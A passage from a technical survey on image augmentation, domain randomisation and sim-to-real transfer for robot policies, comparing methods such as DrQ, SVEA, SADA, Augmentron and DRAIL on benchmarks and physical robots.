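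The two benches do not meet this condition. The rule "left if the table is blue, right if it is white" is correct in 90% of the episodes at both, so comparing them gives no reason to reject it. The target's position predicts the correct action perfectly at both benches, but that advantage was already visible in the combined data. A third bench with a blue table and most of its targets on the right would give a reason to reject the colour rule, which would fail there most of the time.

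Collecting such an environment means changing the real scene, which augmentation was supposed to avoid, but it may not take much data. In CoinRun, 2,000 levels with the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end could largely correct the shortcut, even without an invariance objective. Environments with the coin at that end would leave the shortcut intact, however many were added. If the recordings already contain a few counterexamples, rebalancing the data can give them more weight. Researchers have tried this on a robot's bookshelf task.

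## Comparing and selecting augmentations

When nobody can collect counterexamples, the designer has to choose how to alter the images already recorded. Published comparisons of augmentations need careful reading because researchers first used augmentation in visual reinforcement learning to make agents learn faster, and many studies still judge it by learning speed.

### Small shifts and learning speed

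*Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin et al., 2020) introduced RAD, which crops training images at random positions. *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus, 2020) introduced DrQ, which shifts images by up to four pixels. *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen, 2024) reports that both methods let agents learn from much less experience, even when the training and test environments were the same. In the RAD experiments, rotation, random convolution and masking slowed learning and could make it unstable.

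It is not obvious why small shifts help. The camera in these tasks keeps the agent's body in the centre, so the agent does not have to cope with new positions. A convolutional encoder also responds to a pattern in much the same way wherever the pattern appears. Klee, Walters and Platt, in *Understanding the Mechanism behind Data Augmentation's Success on Image-based RL*, looked for the reason inside the encoder. They measured

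E[sim(f(T(x)), T′(f(x)))],

where T shifts the image x by a few pixels and sim is cosine similarity. The output f(x) is a feature map, a grid of numbers that records where in the image a filter responded. If T′ shifts the map by the corresponding distance, the formula measures equivariance, which is high when the map moves along with the image. If T′ leaves the map alone, it measures invariance, which is high when the map hardly changes.

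On the task where Klee and co-authors took these measurements, training with random shifts raised both properties in the last convolutional layer. A smooth map can have both, although they sound incompatible. Suppose one row of a map is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). If the image moves by one place, the row becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and its similarity to the old row is 0. A smoother row, (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), has a similarity of 0.67 to its shifted version. Klee and co-authors found smoother maps in agents trained with shifts. They suggest that these maps are easier for the next layers to use because a small movement no longer produces an entirely new input.

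They consider the explanation incomplete. Blurring the last feature map, or randomly switching off most of its values during training, worked as well as random shifts on some tasks but not on others.

Faster learning does not show that an agent has stopped using a spurious feature. Shifting an image of a blue table leaves the table blue, so its colour predicts the target's position as well as before. Shifts could even help a robot arm learn sooner to use the colour to locate the target.

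In *DR2*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found signs that encoders trained with random shifts still contain harmful information. They set random parts of the representation to zero while trained agents performed an object-spinning task. Some agents, including one trained with DrQ's successor DrQ-v2, then scored higher than with the full representation. With many random masks, a few would probably raise the score by chance, so the finding is only suggestive.

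### Why strong augmentation disturbs value learning

DrQ and related methods store past experience and learn from it repeatedly. For each stored step, with image o, action a, reward r and next image o′, they train the critic to match the target

y = r + γ·Q̄(o′, a′).

Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, and a′ is the action that the actor chooses for o′. The target is an estimate, so an error in one value can spread to the values of earlier states.

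*Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2021) traces the instability to two causes. First, altering the next frame o′ makes the target random. If the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the critic's estimates for three recolourings of the same o′ are 6, 10 and 14, the target for a single recorded step is 5.9, 9.9 or 13.9, depending on the recolouring. An odd recolouring can also lead the actor to choose a bad a′. Second, altered images vary so much that they dominate training, and the critic's estimates become worse for clean images too.

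Their method, SVEA, computes y from the clean next image and trains the critic on both versions of the current one:

½(Q(o, a) − y)² + ½(Q(aug(o), a) − y)².

The actor trains only on clean images. It can still become more robust, because it uses the encoder that the critic trains.

Hansen and his co-authors compared SVEA with DrQ under six augmentations on five tasks. SVEA learned faster in 27 of the 30 cases. The table shows the average return on the same five tasks in DMControl-GB, where the maximum return is 1,000. All agents trained in one fixed scene.

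| Test scenes | DrQ | SVEA, random convolution | SVEA, random overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New colours | 603 | 895 | 889 |
| Video backgrounds | 578 | 687 | 848 |

Random convolution helped much more with new colours than with videos, while random overlay did well on both. An augmentation can therefore help without resembling the test conditions, although resemblance did matter for the videos here.

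The next table gives success rates, in per cent, for a simulated arm. The new scenes changed the colours, lighting, background and camera position.

| Method | Reach, training scene | Reach, new scenes | Push, training scene | Push, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 100 | 60 | 76 | 26 |
| DrQ, random convolution | 59 | 77 | 13 | 12 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 100 | 89 | 72 | 48 |

DrQ learned to reach perfectly in the training scene but still failed in 40% of attempts in new scenes. Adding random convolution to all of DrQ's inputs made the arm better at reaching in new scenes than in the training scene, probably because it had learned only from altered images. With this change, however, the arm hardly learned to push. SVEA avoided most of this damage, although it still failed in about half of its attempts to push in new scenes.

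### Altering the actor's images too

SVEA relies on the encoder to keep the alteration from affecting the actor. Almuzairee and colleagues point out two ways this can fail. Rotating the image changes the feature maps of a convolutional encoder, so an actor trained only on upright images receives unfamiliar input. Even with colour changes, the critic's layers may learn to cancel the difference. The critic's loss is then low, but the encoder's output still depends on colour, which the actor has not learned to handle.

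Their method, SADA, therefore gives the actor both clean and altered images. The critic judges the actor's choice from the clean image, so the actor's loss on an altered image is

−Q(o, π(aug(o))).

If the actor chooses a bad action because the image has been rotated, the critic can still assign that action a low value. SADA trains the critic the same way SVEA does.

Almuzairee and colleagues trained agents on six simulated tasks using a mixture of rotations, shifts of up to 16 pixels, random convolution and overlay. The table gives average returns in new scenes.

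| Method | Rotated or shifted scenes | New colours or videos |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 184 | 322 |
| DrQ, all inputs altered | 217 | 246 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 |
| SADA, actor's inputs only | 655 | 432 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 |

Nearly all of the gain on rotated and shifted scenes came from altering the actor's images. For colours and videos, altering the critic's images mattered more, and altering both worked best. Keeping some of the critic's inputs clean was also essential, since altering every input to its update, including the next image, cut SADA's average over all the scenes from 674 to 335.

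SADA did not always lead. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, for example, it scored 252 under mild colour changes, while plain DrQ scored 341. Strong augmentation can lower the score when the test differs little from training.

Rotating the image does not change the correct action in these tasks, because the actions are forces at the joints. For an arm whose actions are directions in the camera image, rotation would cause the same mismatch as mirroring.

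### Vision-language-action models trained with PPO

Grooten and Vanschoren tested whether these lessons apply to large pretrained models, using π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, which had both already learned ten LIBERO tasks from demonstrations. They trained the models further with PPO for 300 rounds of 512 episodes, using clean images in the episodes and altered ones only in the updates. They then tested the models with one attempt at each of 1,662 LIBERO-Plus tasks with new textures, lighting, object layouts, camera positions or sensor noise.

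With random overlay, success depended almost entirely on which network received the altered images. The table shows the average success rate, in per cent, across the five kinds of change.

| Training | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 56.7 | 27.0 |
| PPO, clean images | 73.9 | 66.0 |
| PPO, altered images for actor and critic | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| PPO, altered images for actor only | 4.3 | 0.0 |
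| PPO, altered images for critic | 81.7 | 66.0 |

In the last row, the critic trained on clean and altered images with equal weight. Three of the four failed runs ended after 100 rounds.

Grooten and Vanschoren attribute the collapse to the actor producing bad actions for altered images, which causes PPO to discard too many updates. PPO divides the probability of a recorded action under the current policy by its probability when the agent took it, and limits the update if this ratio leaves a narrow range, here 0.8 to 1.2. If the policy gives an action a probability of 0.5 for the clean image and 0.2 for the altered one, the ratio is 0.4 before the policy has changed. If the action turned out badly, the policy then learns nothing from it, because PPO treats the low ratio as a sign that the policy has already moved far enough away from that action.

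This finding seems to contradict SADA, but SADA gives the actor a mix of clean and altered images and does not use PPO's ratio, while Grooten and Vanschoren gave the actor only altered images. They also did not test a separate consistency term like PAIR-VLA's, which improved the same π0.5 model under PPO. Their advice to augment "the critic, not the actor" is therefore safest to read as a warning against computing PPO's policy update on altered images.

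The gain from altering the critic's images also needs a different explanation from SVEA's. Grooten and Vanschoren froze the pretrained vision and language layers, so training could not change the visual representation. The critic could still affect the actor through its estimates of how much better or worse each action was than expected. For a single step, this is

r + γ·V(o′) − V(o),

where V is the critic's value estimate. Better values give the actor better feedback, even though it never sees an altered image.

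It is less clear why better feedback on clean images should make an actor robust to noisy ones. The policy's greater overall competence may be part of the reason, since success on the original tasks also rose, from 93.2% to 98.0%. In the settings listed for GR00T, the critic takes features from the action layers, which were not frozen, so it may have changed the actor more directly.

### Matching the transformation to the change

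Grooten and Vanschoren then compared overlay with random shifts, altering only the critic's images. The table again gives success rates in per cent.

| Model and test | No augmentation | Overlay | Shift | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sensor noise | 40.7 | 67.8 | 54.4 | 49.3 |
| π0.5, camera | 45.7 | 55.1 | 57.7 | 48.4 |
| π0.5, average of five | 73.9 | 81.7 | 78.9 | 75.9 |
| GR00T N1.5, sensor noise | 50.4 | 59.3 | 58.4 | 55.8 |
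| GR00T N1.5, camera | 39.4 | 34.0 | 58.8 | 42.3 |
| GR00T N1.5, layout | 62.3 | 61.6 | 77.1 | 67.5 |
| GR00T N1.5, average of five | 66.0 | 66.0 | 76.0 | 69.0 |

Overlay, which changes appearance, did better than shifts on sensor noise, but shifts, which change framing, did better on new camera positions. Grooten and Vanschoren conclude that each transformation transfers best to the kind of change it most resembles, and they recommend choosing one that addresses the model's weakest point. The match is only approximate, since shifts improved π0.5's success by 13.7 points under sensor noise and by 12.0 points with new cameras.

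Applying both transformations to the same image was worse than using the better one alone. Overlay strength mattered less. With π0.5, every strength from α = 0.1 to α = 0.9 gave an average between 76.6% and 81.7%, above the 73.9% without augmentation.

All these figures come from one training run per setting. Retesting a fixed model changed the average by 0.06 points for π0.5 and 1.77 for GR00T, but that does not measure how much a second training run would differ. The runs also changed order during training. At round 200, π0.5 without augmentation led by as much as 12 points on the camera and noise tests, and the overlay run overtook it only in the last quarter of training. The actor's collapse is too large and consistent to be chance, but the ranking of the augmentations is much less certain.

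Mixing augmentations can work if each image receives only one. For example, T2RD, the method from *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, picks either random convolution or overlay for each batch. It also separates the representation into a part for the task and a part for appearance. The table shows average returns on three DMControl-GB tasks, with five training runs each.

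| Augmentation | New colours | Easy videos | Hard videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random convolution | 925 | 634 | 284 |
| Overlay | 845 | 860 | 609 |
| One or the other | 935 | 928 | 818 |

The mixture did better than either transformation alone, even on the changes that suited that transformation. It also raised SVEA's score on hard videos from 335 to 650 on one task and from 393 to 592 on another. T2RD did better when it used the two transformations equally, scoring 833 on hard videos for one task, compared with 459 when it used overlay for only a tenth of the batches.

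In an earlier study, *Learning Better with Less*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion about mixing, but they measured learning speed. They tried three common ways of combining augmentations, including switching between them at random, and none made agents learn faster than the individual augmentations did. They define an augmentation's hardness as an ordinary agent's return on clean images divided by its return on altered ones. If an agent scores 800 on clean images and 400 on altered ones, the hardness is 2. Learning slowed sharply as hardness rose, while a greater variety of positions at the same hardness helped.

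Mild, varied shifts are therefore the better choice for fast learning. If the agent is expected to face new colours and backgrounds, the designer may have to accept a stronger augmentation and use clean images for the parts of training it would disrupt.

### Choosing augmentations that hide the domain

Matching requires knowing how the new scenes will differ. Ilse and colleagues proposed a way to choose without this knowledge, provided that the training images come from several labelled domains, such as laboratories. The equivalence condition requires an augmentation to randomise everything that the domain affects, so they look for transformations that make the domain hard to recognise. Their list contains brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, and vertical and horizontal flips. The algorithm has three steps:

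1. Divide the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
2. For each transformation, train a classifier to guess the domain while applying that transformation to the training images, and record its accuracy on the validation set.
3. Average the accuracy over five runs and select the transformation with the lowest result, along with any others within its standard error.

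The final classifier then trains on the actual task with the selected transformations. The same procedure can choose a transformation's strength. With handwritten digits rotated by 30, 60 or 90 degrees, the domain classifier's accuracy was 92.6% with extra rotation of up to 15 degrees either way, 69.8% with up to 90 degrees, and 51.7% with rotation by any angle.

Guessing among three domains would give about 33%, so even rotating through the full circle left some clue to the domain. The program may have already rotated these digits once, which blurs an image at 30 or 60 degrees but not at 90, and the classifier could have used that blur.

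Ilse and colleagues tested the whole procedure on three image datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy on a domain absent from training. For rotated digits and PACS, the figure is the average over four choices of that domain.

| Training | Rotated digits | Colored MNIST | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 85.7 | 17.1 | 67.1 |
| Best competing method | 88.3 | 68.7 | 73.4 |
| Selected augmentations | 95.9 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
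| All ten augmentations | 70.5 | 65.4 | 58.8 |

The algorithm selected rotation for the rotated digits, hue and translation for Colored MNIST, and the four colour changes for PACS. Ilse's group deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the digits in Colored MNIST, so a model that relies on shape can be right at most 75% of the time. The result with the selected augmentations is close to that limit. Using all ten augmentations was much worse than using the selected ones on every dataset, and on PACS it was worse than using none.

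The domain classifier clearly distinguished between augmentations only on the rotated digits, where its accuracy was 64.7% with rotation and at least 88.8% with any other transformation. On PACS, its accuracy was between 96.0% and 97.0% for all ten transformations. Saturation had the lowest accuracy, 96.03%, with a standard error of 0.43 points. Rotation, which is harmful on PACS, missed selection by only 0.13 points.

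On Colored MNIST, the classifier identified the training domain with close to 50% accuracy under every transformation, no better than guessing between the two. The domains differ only in how often colour matches the label, 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Since a quarter of the labels are wrong, colour matches the digit's shape in 65% of the images in one domain and 70% in the other. Even the best possible classifier would therefore identify the domain only 52.5% of the time. Hue was selected and rotation was not, but the classifier's accuracy differed between them by only about two thousandths of a percentage point.

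Colour usually matches the label in both domains of Colored MNIST, so the domains also share the same shortcut. Hiding the domain is therefore a different aim from hiding the colour. The algorithm selected hue, which is a good outcome but weak evidence for the criterion.

### When hiding the domain also hides the target

A transformation can hide the domain by destroying the causal feature. Ilse and colleagues limit the strength of each transformation so that it does not erase the whole image, but the limit does not specifically protect the causal feature. The two benches show how the algorithm can then make the wrong choice.

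Suppose the shelves are out of view and the benches look alike apart from the table's colour and the target's position. One candidate augmentation recolours the table at random and leaves the target visible. Another covers the whole tabletop with a random colour, which hides the target.

| Augmentation | Accuracy in guessing the bench | Best success rate of a policy trained on these images |
|---|---|---|
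| None | 100% | 100% |
| Recolour the table only | 90% | 100% |
| Cover the whole tabletop | 50% | 50% |

After perfect recolouring, the classifier still predicts the bench correctly 90% of the time, because the target is usually on the left at bench 1 and on the right at bench 2. Covering the tabletop removes this cue as well, so the algorithm selects the second candidate, even though it hides the target that the arm has to reach.

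The problem arises whenever the right action is more common in one domain than in another, which is the same situation that creates the spurious correlation. Ilse's group make a related criticism of other methods, proving in an appendix that a representation that looks the same in every domain must cause errors if label frequencies differ between domains. Their own selection rule has a milder form of this weakness, because it also rewards removing information about the domain, regardless of where that information came from.

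One possible fix is to compare benches only among episodes with the same correct action. If the target is on the left in every image, the classifier can't use its position to identify the bench. Recolouring the table and covering the tabletop would then hide the bench equally well. A second test, measuring how well a policy can still choose the correct action, would distinguish them.

The algorithm also needs domain labels, but a robot dataset may not record where each episode took place. In DMControl-GB, agents train in a single fixed scene, so there are no separate domains to distinguish.

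### Choosing by training return

Raileanu and colleagues (2021) avoid domain labels in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, UCB-DrAC, tries several augmentations during training and prefers those that have recently led to high returns. At update t, it chooses the augmentation f with the highest value of

R̄(f) + c·√(ln t / N(f)).

R̄(f) is the average return after recent uses of f, N(f) is the number of times the method has used f, and c sets the size of the bonus for rarely used augmentations. Suppose that after 100 updates, the method has used shifting 90 times, with a recent average return of 8.0, and random convolution 10 times, with a recent average of 7.6. With c = 1, their scores are 8.23 and 8.28, so the method uses random convolution next.

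The underlying method, DrAC, computes PPO's loss on unaugmented images and adds consistency penalties on the actor and critic as separate terms. This avoids the distorted probability ratio that probably contributed to the collapse in Grooten and Vanschoren's experiments.

Training return can detect some harmful augmentations. At the benches, selecting augmentations by domain leads to the mistake of covering the tabletop, which would force the arm to respond the same way to every target position. The arm's return would then fall, so a method that selects by return would stop using that augmentation.

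However, a shortcut that always works in training does not lower training return. In the original CoinRun levels, running to the right-hand end earns the full reward, so an augmentation whose agent learns this habit scores as high as one whose agent learns to seek the coin. Testing on new levels does not help if the coin is at the right-hand end of those too. At the benches, return would eventually favour an augmentation that led the arm to the target, but an augmentation that helped the arm learn the colour rule quickly could score higher at first.

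Grooten and Vanschoren's results show that success in familiar scenes can be a poor guide to success in new ones. On the original LIBERO tasks, GR00T succeeded 97.4% of the time after training with overlays and 96.4% with shifts, a difference of five episodes in 500. Under visual changes, its success rate was ten percentage points higher with shifts than with overlays.

### Protecting the pixels that the policy uses

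Task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation (TLDA), which Yuan and colleagues introduced in *Don't Touch What Matters* (2022), chooses which parts of an image to alter. It disturbs small parts of the image and measures how much the policy's output changes relative to the size of the disturbance. It then leaves the most sensitive pixels as they are and augments the rest. For a robot arm whose policy already depends on the target, this would leave the target unchanged and recolour the table and wall, without a hand-drawn mask.

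Sensitivity shows which features the policy uses, and these may be spurious. If the arm has learned to go left when the table is blue, its output is most sensitive to the table. TLDA would then protect the table's colour and recolour the target, which preserves the shortcut and makes the target harder to learn from. The method works best when the policy already relies mostly on causal features, so it is more useful for preserving good behaviour than for correcting mistakes.

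This problem cannot show up in DMControl-GB, because the training background never changes and so cannot predict the action. Even there, the evidence for TLDA is mixed. In the comparison published with T2RD, TLDA's average return over five tasks was 867 with new colours and 389 with hard videos, compared with 889 and 470 for SVEA with overlay. SGQN, a related method that learns masks from the parts of the image that affect the critic, averaged 845 and 748. T2RD itself averaged 924 and 703.

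Newer methods make the choice in the representation instead of the image, but the same objection applies. The method in *DR2* learns to weight each number in the representation by how much it helps the agent's training, and it scored higher on average than earlier methods on 26 Atari games with limited experience. But if table colour predicts reward in training, the number that encodes it also helps training and can receive a high weight. T2RD also requires the task part of the representation to predict what happens next, which should discard a shadow or a passing cloud. The paper acknowledges that the method may discard useful information when appearance matters to the task, as when a robot has to judge the ground by its texture.

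A few trials with the pairing of colour and position reversed would test an augmentation more directly, and they don't have to be used in training. But if the designer compares many augmentations on the same few trials, the highest-scoring one may have done well by chance, so it needs to be tested again on new trials.

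## Trials on physical robots

A physical trial exposes a policy to real lighting, camera noise and clutter that no benchmark designer chose. But each attempt takes a person's time, so many comparisons use only 10 to 50 attempts per condition. The Jaco arm comparison, for example, used ten per method. Moving a robot to another room also changes the light, the background and the camera view at once, so the success rate alone doesn't show which of these the policy relied on. Xing's group is an exception in that its reviewers also scored which task the arm was attempting.

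Most recent trials train by imitation because trial and error on hardware is slow and can be dangerous. Agents that learn from reward usually train in simulation and encounter real images only afterwards. Researchers first used texture randomisation on robots to address this change from simulated to real images.

### A detector trained on random textures

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network only on simulated pictures to locate an object on a table. Every surface had a random plain colour, gradient or chequered pattern. The lights, the camera position and the number of distracting objects also varied. Even the target's colour was random, so the network could recognise it only by size and shape.

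The detector's average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 webcam images of eight geometric objects, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using the detector with ordinary motion-planning software picked up the target in 38 of 40 cluttered scenes.

Rabinovitz and colleagues later wrote the training objective of domain randomisation as

E_e E_x E_{y|x,e}[ℓ(o(x, e), y)],

where x is a relevant property such as an object's pose, e is an irrelevant one such as its texture, and the simulator draws the two independently. If the label y does not depend on e, the loss favours predictions that ignore e. Drawing the texture this way is an intervention on it.

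Tobin and colleagues tested how much variety was necessary by keeping the number of training images at 10,000 and changing the number of distinct sets of textures and lights. The error rose considerably with fewer than 1,000 sets. With 1,000 sets, 1,000 images worked about as well as 10,000, so new textures helped more than new object positions in small datasets. Textures and lights varied together, so the experiment does not separate their effects.

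The group also trained a detector without distracting objects, and this comparison is more informative about shortcuts. The detector's error was 1.5 cm when the target was alone. With other objects present, its error was 7.2 cm, compared with 1.8 cm for the full method. When the target is always alone in training, finding any object on the table works as well as finding the one with the right shape, much as running right works as well as seeking the coin in CoinRun. Randomizing all the textures, as in the other experiments, did not prevent this failure.

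### Variation and realism

Tobin's group proposed that a network trained on enough variety in simulation would handle the real world as one more variation. A stronger claim is that variety matters more than realism. In 2018, *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* supported this claim with an object detector that performed well after training on deliberately unrealistic scenes. After further training on real images, it outperformed a detector trained only on real images.

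Alghonaim and Johns (2020), in *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer*, found that rendering quality greatly affected accuracy on real images. They trained networks to estimate an object's position and orientation from 30,000 rendered images at each of eight quality levels, then tested them on real photographs. The error across the image plane was 4.37 cm at the lowest level, 1.44 cm once the simulator had directional lights, and 0.53 cm at the highest level. When rendering time was limited, making a quarter of the images high-quality brought most of the benefit.

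This experiment assumed that the colours of the object and background were known, so it tested realistic light and shadow rather than realistic textures. Shadows are also part of the useful information because they help show where an object is. When the two researchers tested unknown, cluttered backgrounds, random textures and distractors were both important.

Xue, He and colleagues (2025), in *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, compared flat colours with realistic materials for a humanoid robot that opens doors. Averaged over three kinds of door, success was 12% without visual randomisation, 68% with random flat colours and lighting, and 84% with realistic materials and the same lighting. Most of the gain therefore came from random flat colours and lighting. The realistic materials were more varied than the flat colours, so realism alone does not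 explain the remaining 16 points. This comparison probably took place in simulation. The physical robot, which used the full method, succeeded in 83% of attempts, about the same as expert human operators.

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the largest physical comparison, with more than 10,000 real trials. They trained a vision-language-action (VLA) model on simulated demonstrations of five tasks, randomising different parts of the scene. The table gives the average success rate in the real trials across all tasks.

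| Randomised in simulation | Real success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2 |
| Distracting objects | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 12.9 |
| Background textures | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 20.8 |
| Table height | 26.6 |
| Table height, camera and background | 34.2 |
| All five | 37.8 |

Varying the table height helped most. Recolouring cannot reproduce this change because a higher table requires a different movement, which the simulator can provide in a new demonstration. Randomising background textures alone still roughly doubled the success rate.

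Drawing a new background for every frame instead of every episode also raised the average real-world success rate from 15.4% to 21.0%. With only 100 demonstrations per task, a background that lasts a whole episode appears with few object layouts. A network could therefore use it to recall the recorded movement, but not if the background changes every frame.

Jin and colleagues also found that more realistic rendering improved success on real robots, though going beyond a medium setting helped little. In *DemoFoundry*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a video generator to make simulated recordings photorealistic. On a real robot, policies trained on these recordings did better than those trained on the raw simulation, and nearly as well as those trained on the same number of real demonstrations. These later results contradict the general claim that realism matters little, although unrealistic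 variation in the training images can be enough for locating simple shapes.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

Jin's group trained some policies further with reinforcement learning. The average success rate in real-world trials was 5.6% after imitation alone, 33.4% after reinforcement learning without randomising the simulator, and 42.8% with randomisation. Randomisation still helped agents that learned from reward, but most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning.

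*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) lists earlier successes of this kind, including a robot hand that turned objects using camera images and another that manipulated a Rubik's Cube. Both projects randomised the physics as well as the visuals, so their results do not show the effect of visual randomisation alone.

In both kinds of training, a change is safe only if the correct action stays the same or the data contains the new correct action. Imitation has no critic, so it avoids the instability of value learning. When the simulator is randomised, a PPO agent acts and learns on the same image, which avoids the distorted probability ratio that probably caused the collapse in Grooten and Vanschoren's experiments.

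To avoid training a critic on images, Xue and colleagues first trained a teacher with exact information about the door, then trained a student to imitate it from camera images. Finally, they improved the student by comparing the returns of groups of attempts.

### Replacing half of the real recordings

*Augmentron* (Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues, 2026) altered real recordings instead of simulated ones. The robot had two fixed cameras and two on its wrists, so editing each frame separately could make each camera show a different room. Augmentron first marks the pixels of the robot and the task objects to protect them from editing. It locates the robot from its recorded joint angles and the objects with a segmentation model. It then takes the median of each remaining pixel over time to produce a picture of the scene without the moving objects.

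An image generator then produces a new worktop and a new room, with the room made of six pictures that form the inside of a cube. The program renders both from each camera's recorded position and pastes the original robot and objects on top. All views show the same new scene, and the recorded actions stay the same.

The main comparison was between two ways of fine-tuning π0.5 on three tasks. The first used 1,793 real demonstrations. The second replaced half of them with altered copies, so each demonstration still appeared exactly once, in original or altered form, and the amount of training was equal. The table gives success rates in per cent, based on 50 trials per task and 150 for each pooled figure.

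| Test and training data | Cup on saucer | Fold towel | Flower in vase | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene, real | 86 | 68 | 46 | 66.7 |
| Familiar scene, half altered | 72 | 88 | 70 | 76.7 |
| New distractors, real | 16 | 26 | 12 | 18.0 |
| New distractors, half altered | 52 | 52 | 32 | 45.3 |
| Steel worktop, real | 78 | 54 | 20 | 50.7 |
| Steel worktop, half altered | 80 | 94 | 28 | 67.3 |

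The gain with distractors, from 27 successes to 68, is far too large to be chance variation between trials. The gain in the familiar scene is less certain, and performance on the cup task fell there. Each recipe had only one training run per task, so the figures don't show how much results vary between runs.

The results are consistent with the original policy having depended on irrelevant parts of the scene, but they do not prove that it had learned a spurious correlation. If the room looked much the same in every recording, its appearance could not have predicted the correct movement, and the policy may have failed because the new images were unfamiliar. A test that deliberately correlated the room's appearance with the correct movement would distinguish these explanations.

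Another comparison bears on whether augmented backgrounds need to look realistic. A simple baseline covered everything outside the protected pixels with static, blur, large blocks, black or altered colours. It succeeded in 52.0% of trials with distractors, close to the 53.3% for RoboEngine, which generates new backgrounds. A larger Augmentron dataset reached 66.0%, but it contained three times the original volume of data, compared with twice the original volume for the other two. Most of Augmentron's lead over the simple baseline came from the vase task.

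### Altering the target as well as the background

Excluding the target's pixels from augmentation also preserves any spurious features of the target. If every cup in the recordings is white, a policy can still depend on that color even when augmentation changes everything else in the room.

Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning*, use a method named DRAIL that augments the task-relevant region of an image differently from the rest. A person marks the relevant region in the first frame of each demonstration, and a program tracks it through the remaining frames. The method overlays complex fractal patterns on everything outside that region. The designer chooses changes inside it that suit the task, such as recolouring a tomato or adding leaves around a carrot. For lettuce, where the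 robot has to reach the most damaged leaf, the method pastes in leaves with little or no damage so that the correct target stays the same.

The table gives successes in scenes with a new appearance.

| Task | Both regions altered | Relevant region only | Background only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp artificial tomato | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Grasp artificial carrot | 19 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
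| Choose the right lettuce leaf | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Align gripper with that leaf | 11 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 6 of 15 |

Altering only the background did not help with the tomato because the test changed the tomato's colour. The test colours were orange and yellow, but the augmentation had already used orange, so they were not entirely new. The lettuce test was harder and used real plants, but 15 trials are too few to rank the methods reliably.

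Hattori and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a policy's output. With both alterations, the highlighted pixels were concentrated on the crop. Such maps don't show whether the policy uses colour or shape there.

To compute their numerical measure, they train one network to predict the output of a fixed random network from the encoder's vectors. The prediction error tends to be larger for unfamiliar vectors, and the measure is the difference between the average errors in the demonstration and test scenes. DRAIL had the lowest value in all three tasks, but for lettuce its advantage over altering only the relevant region was not statistically significant. Unlike the sensitivity ratio in *PICA-WAM*, the measure does not correct for the scale of the vectors. An encoder that gave every image the same vector would also score zero, the best possible value.

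### The same images with and without an invariance objective

Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2025), in *Invariance Co-training for Robot Visual Generalization*, tested whether varied images are more useful with an explicit objective. Their method adds pictures of motionless scenes, taken from different viewpoints or with different lighting and clutter. These need no recorded actions, so they are cheaper to collect than demonstrations. The training loss is

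L = L_imitation + λ₁·L_alignment + λ₂·L_camera + λ₃·L_boxes.

The alignment term pulls together the vectors for two views of the same state and pushes apart those for different states. The other terms train the encoder to produce vectors that can be used to predict how the camera's position changed and where objects are.

In 20 real-robot trials per method, average success was about 40% higher than with plain imitation and 18% higher than with demonstrations altered by image generators. The generators could not produce convincing views after large camera rotations, so part of the 18% gain came from better images.

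A comparison using DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, better isolates the effect of the training objective. From new viewpoints, ordinary imitation learning with these recordings added succeeded in only about 20% to 30% of trials. Using the same recordings with the additional losses raised success to 60% on one task and 70% on another. With new distractors, the gain was 20 percentage points, or only four more successes in 20 trials.

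Varied data alone was therefore not enough, but invariance does not explain the whole gain. Removing the camera and box loss terms lowered success by 25 points for new viewpoints and 32.5 points for distractors. The camera term requires the encoder to keep information about the viewpoint. The encoder's output passes through a separate small network for each loss, so the vectors can match after one of these networks even when the encoder's own output differs between views.

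### Removing demonstrations instead of altering them

The bookshelf task in *CUPID*, where horizontal pulls were more common with a white background, shows what a designer can do without changing any image. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of horizontal and vertical pulls, so only their pairing with the background was unbalanced. The method runs the trained policy 25 times and labels each run R = 1 for success or R = −1 for failure. It then estimates the influence of each demonstration ξ on the expected return:

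Ψ(ξ) = E[(R/H) · Σ Σ Ψ_action].

H is the number of steps in a run. Ψ_action estimates how much giving more weight to one recorded step would raise the log-probability of one action in the run. The sums cover all such step-action pairs. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely therefore gets a low score.

Filtering out low-scoring demonstrations removed many horizontal pulls with a white background and made the dataset more balanced. After retraining, the robot succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%), up from 11 (44%). A rival method, which trained classifiers to tell successful runs from failed ones, appeared to attribute failures to the book stacked on top, which is a causal feature because it determines which way the robot should pull.

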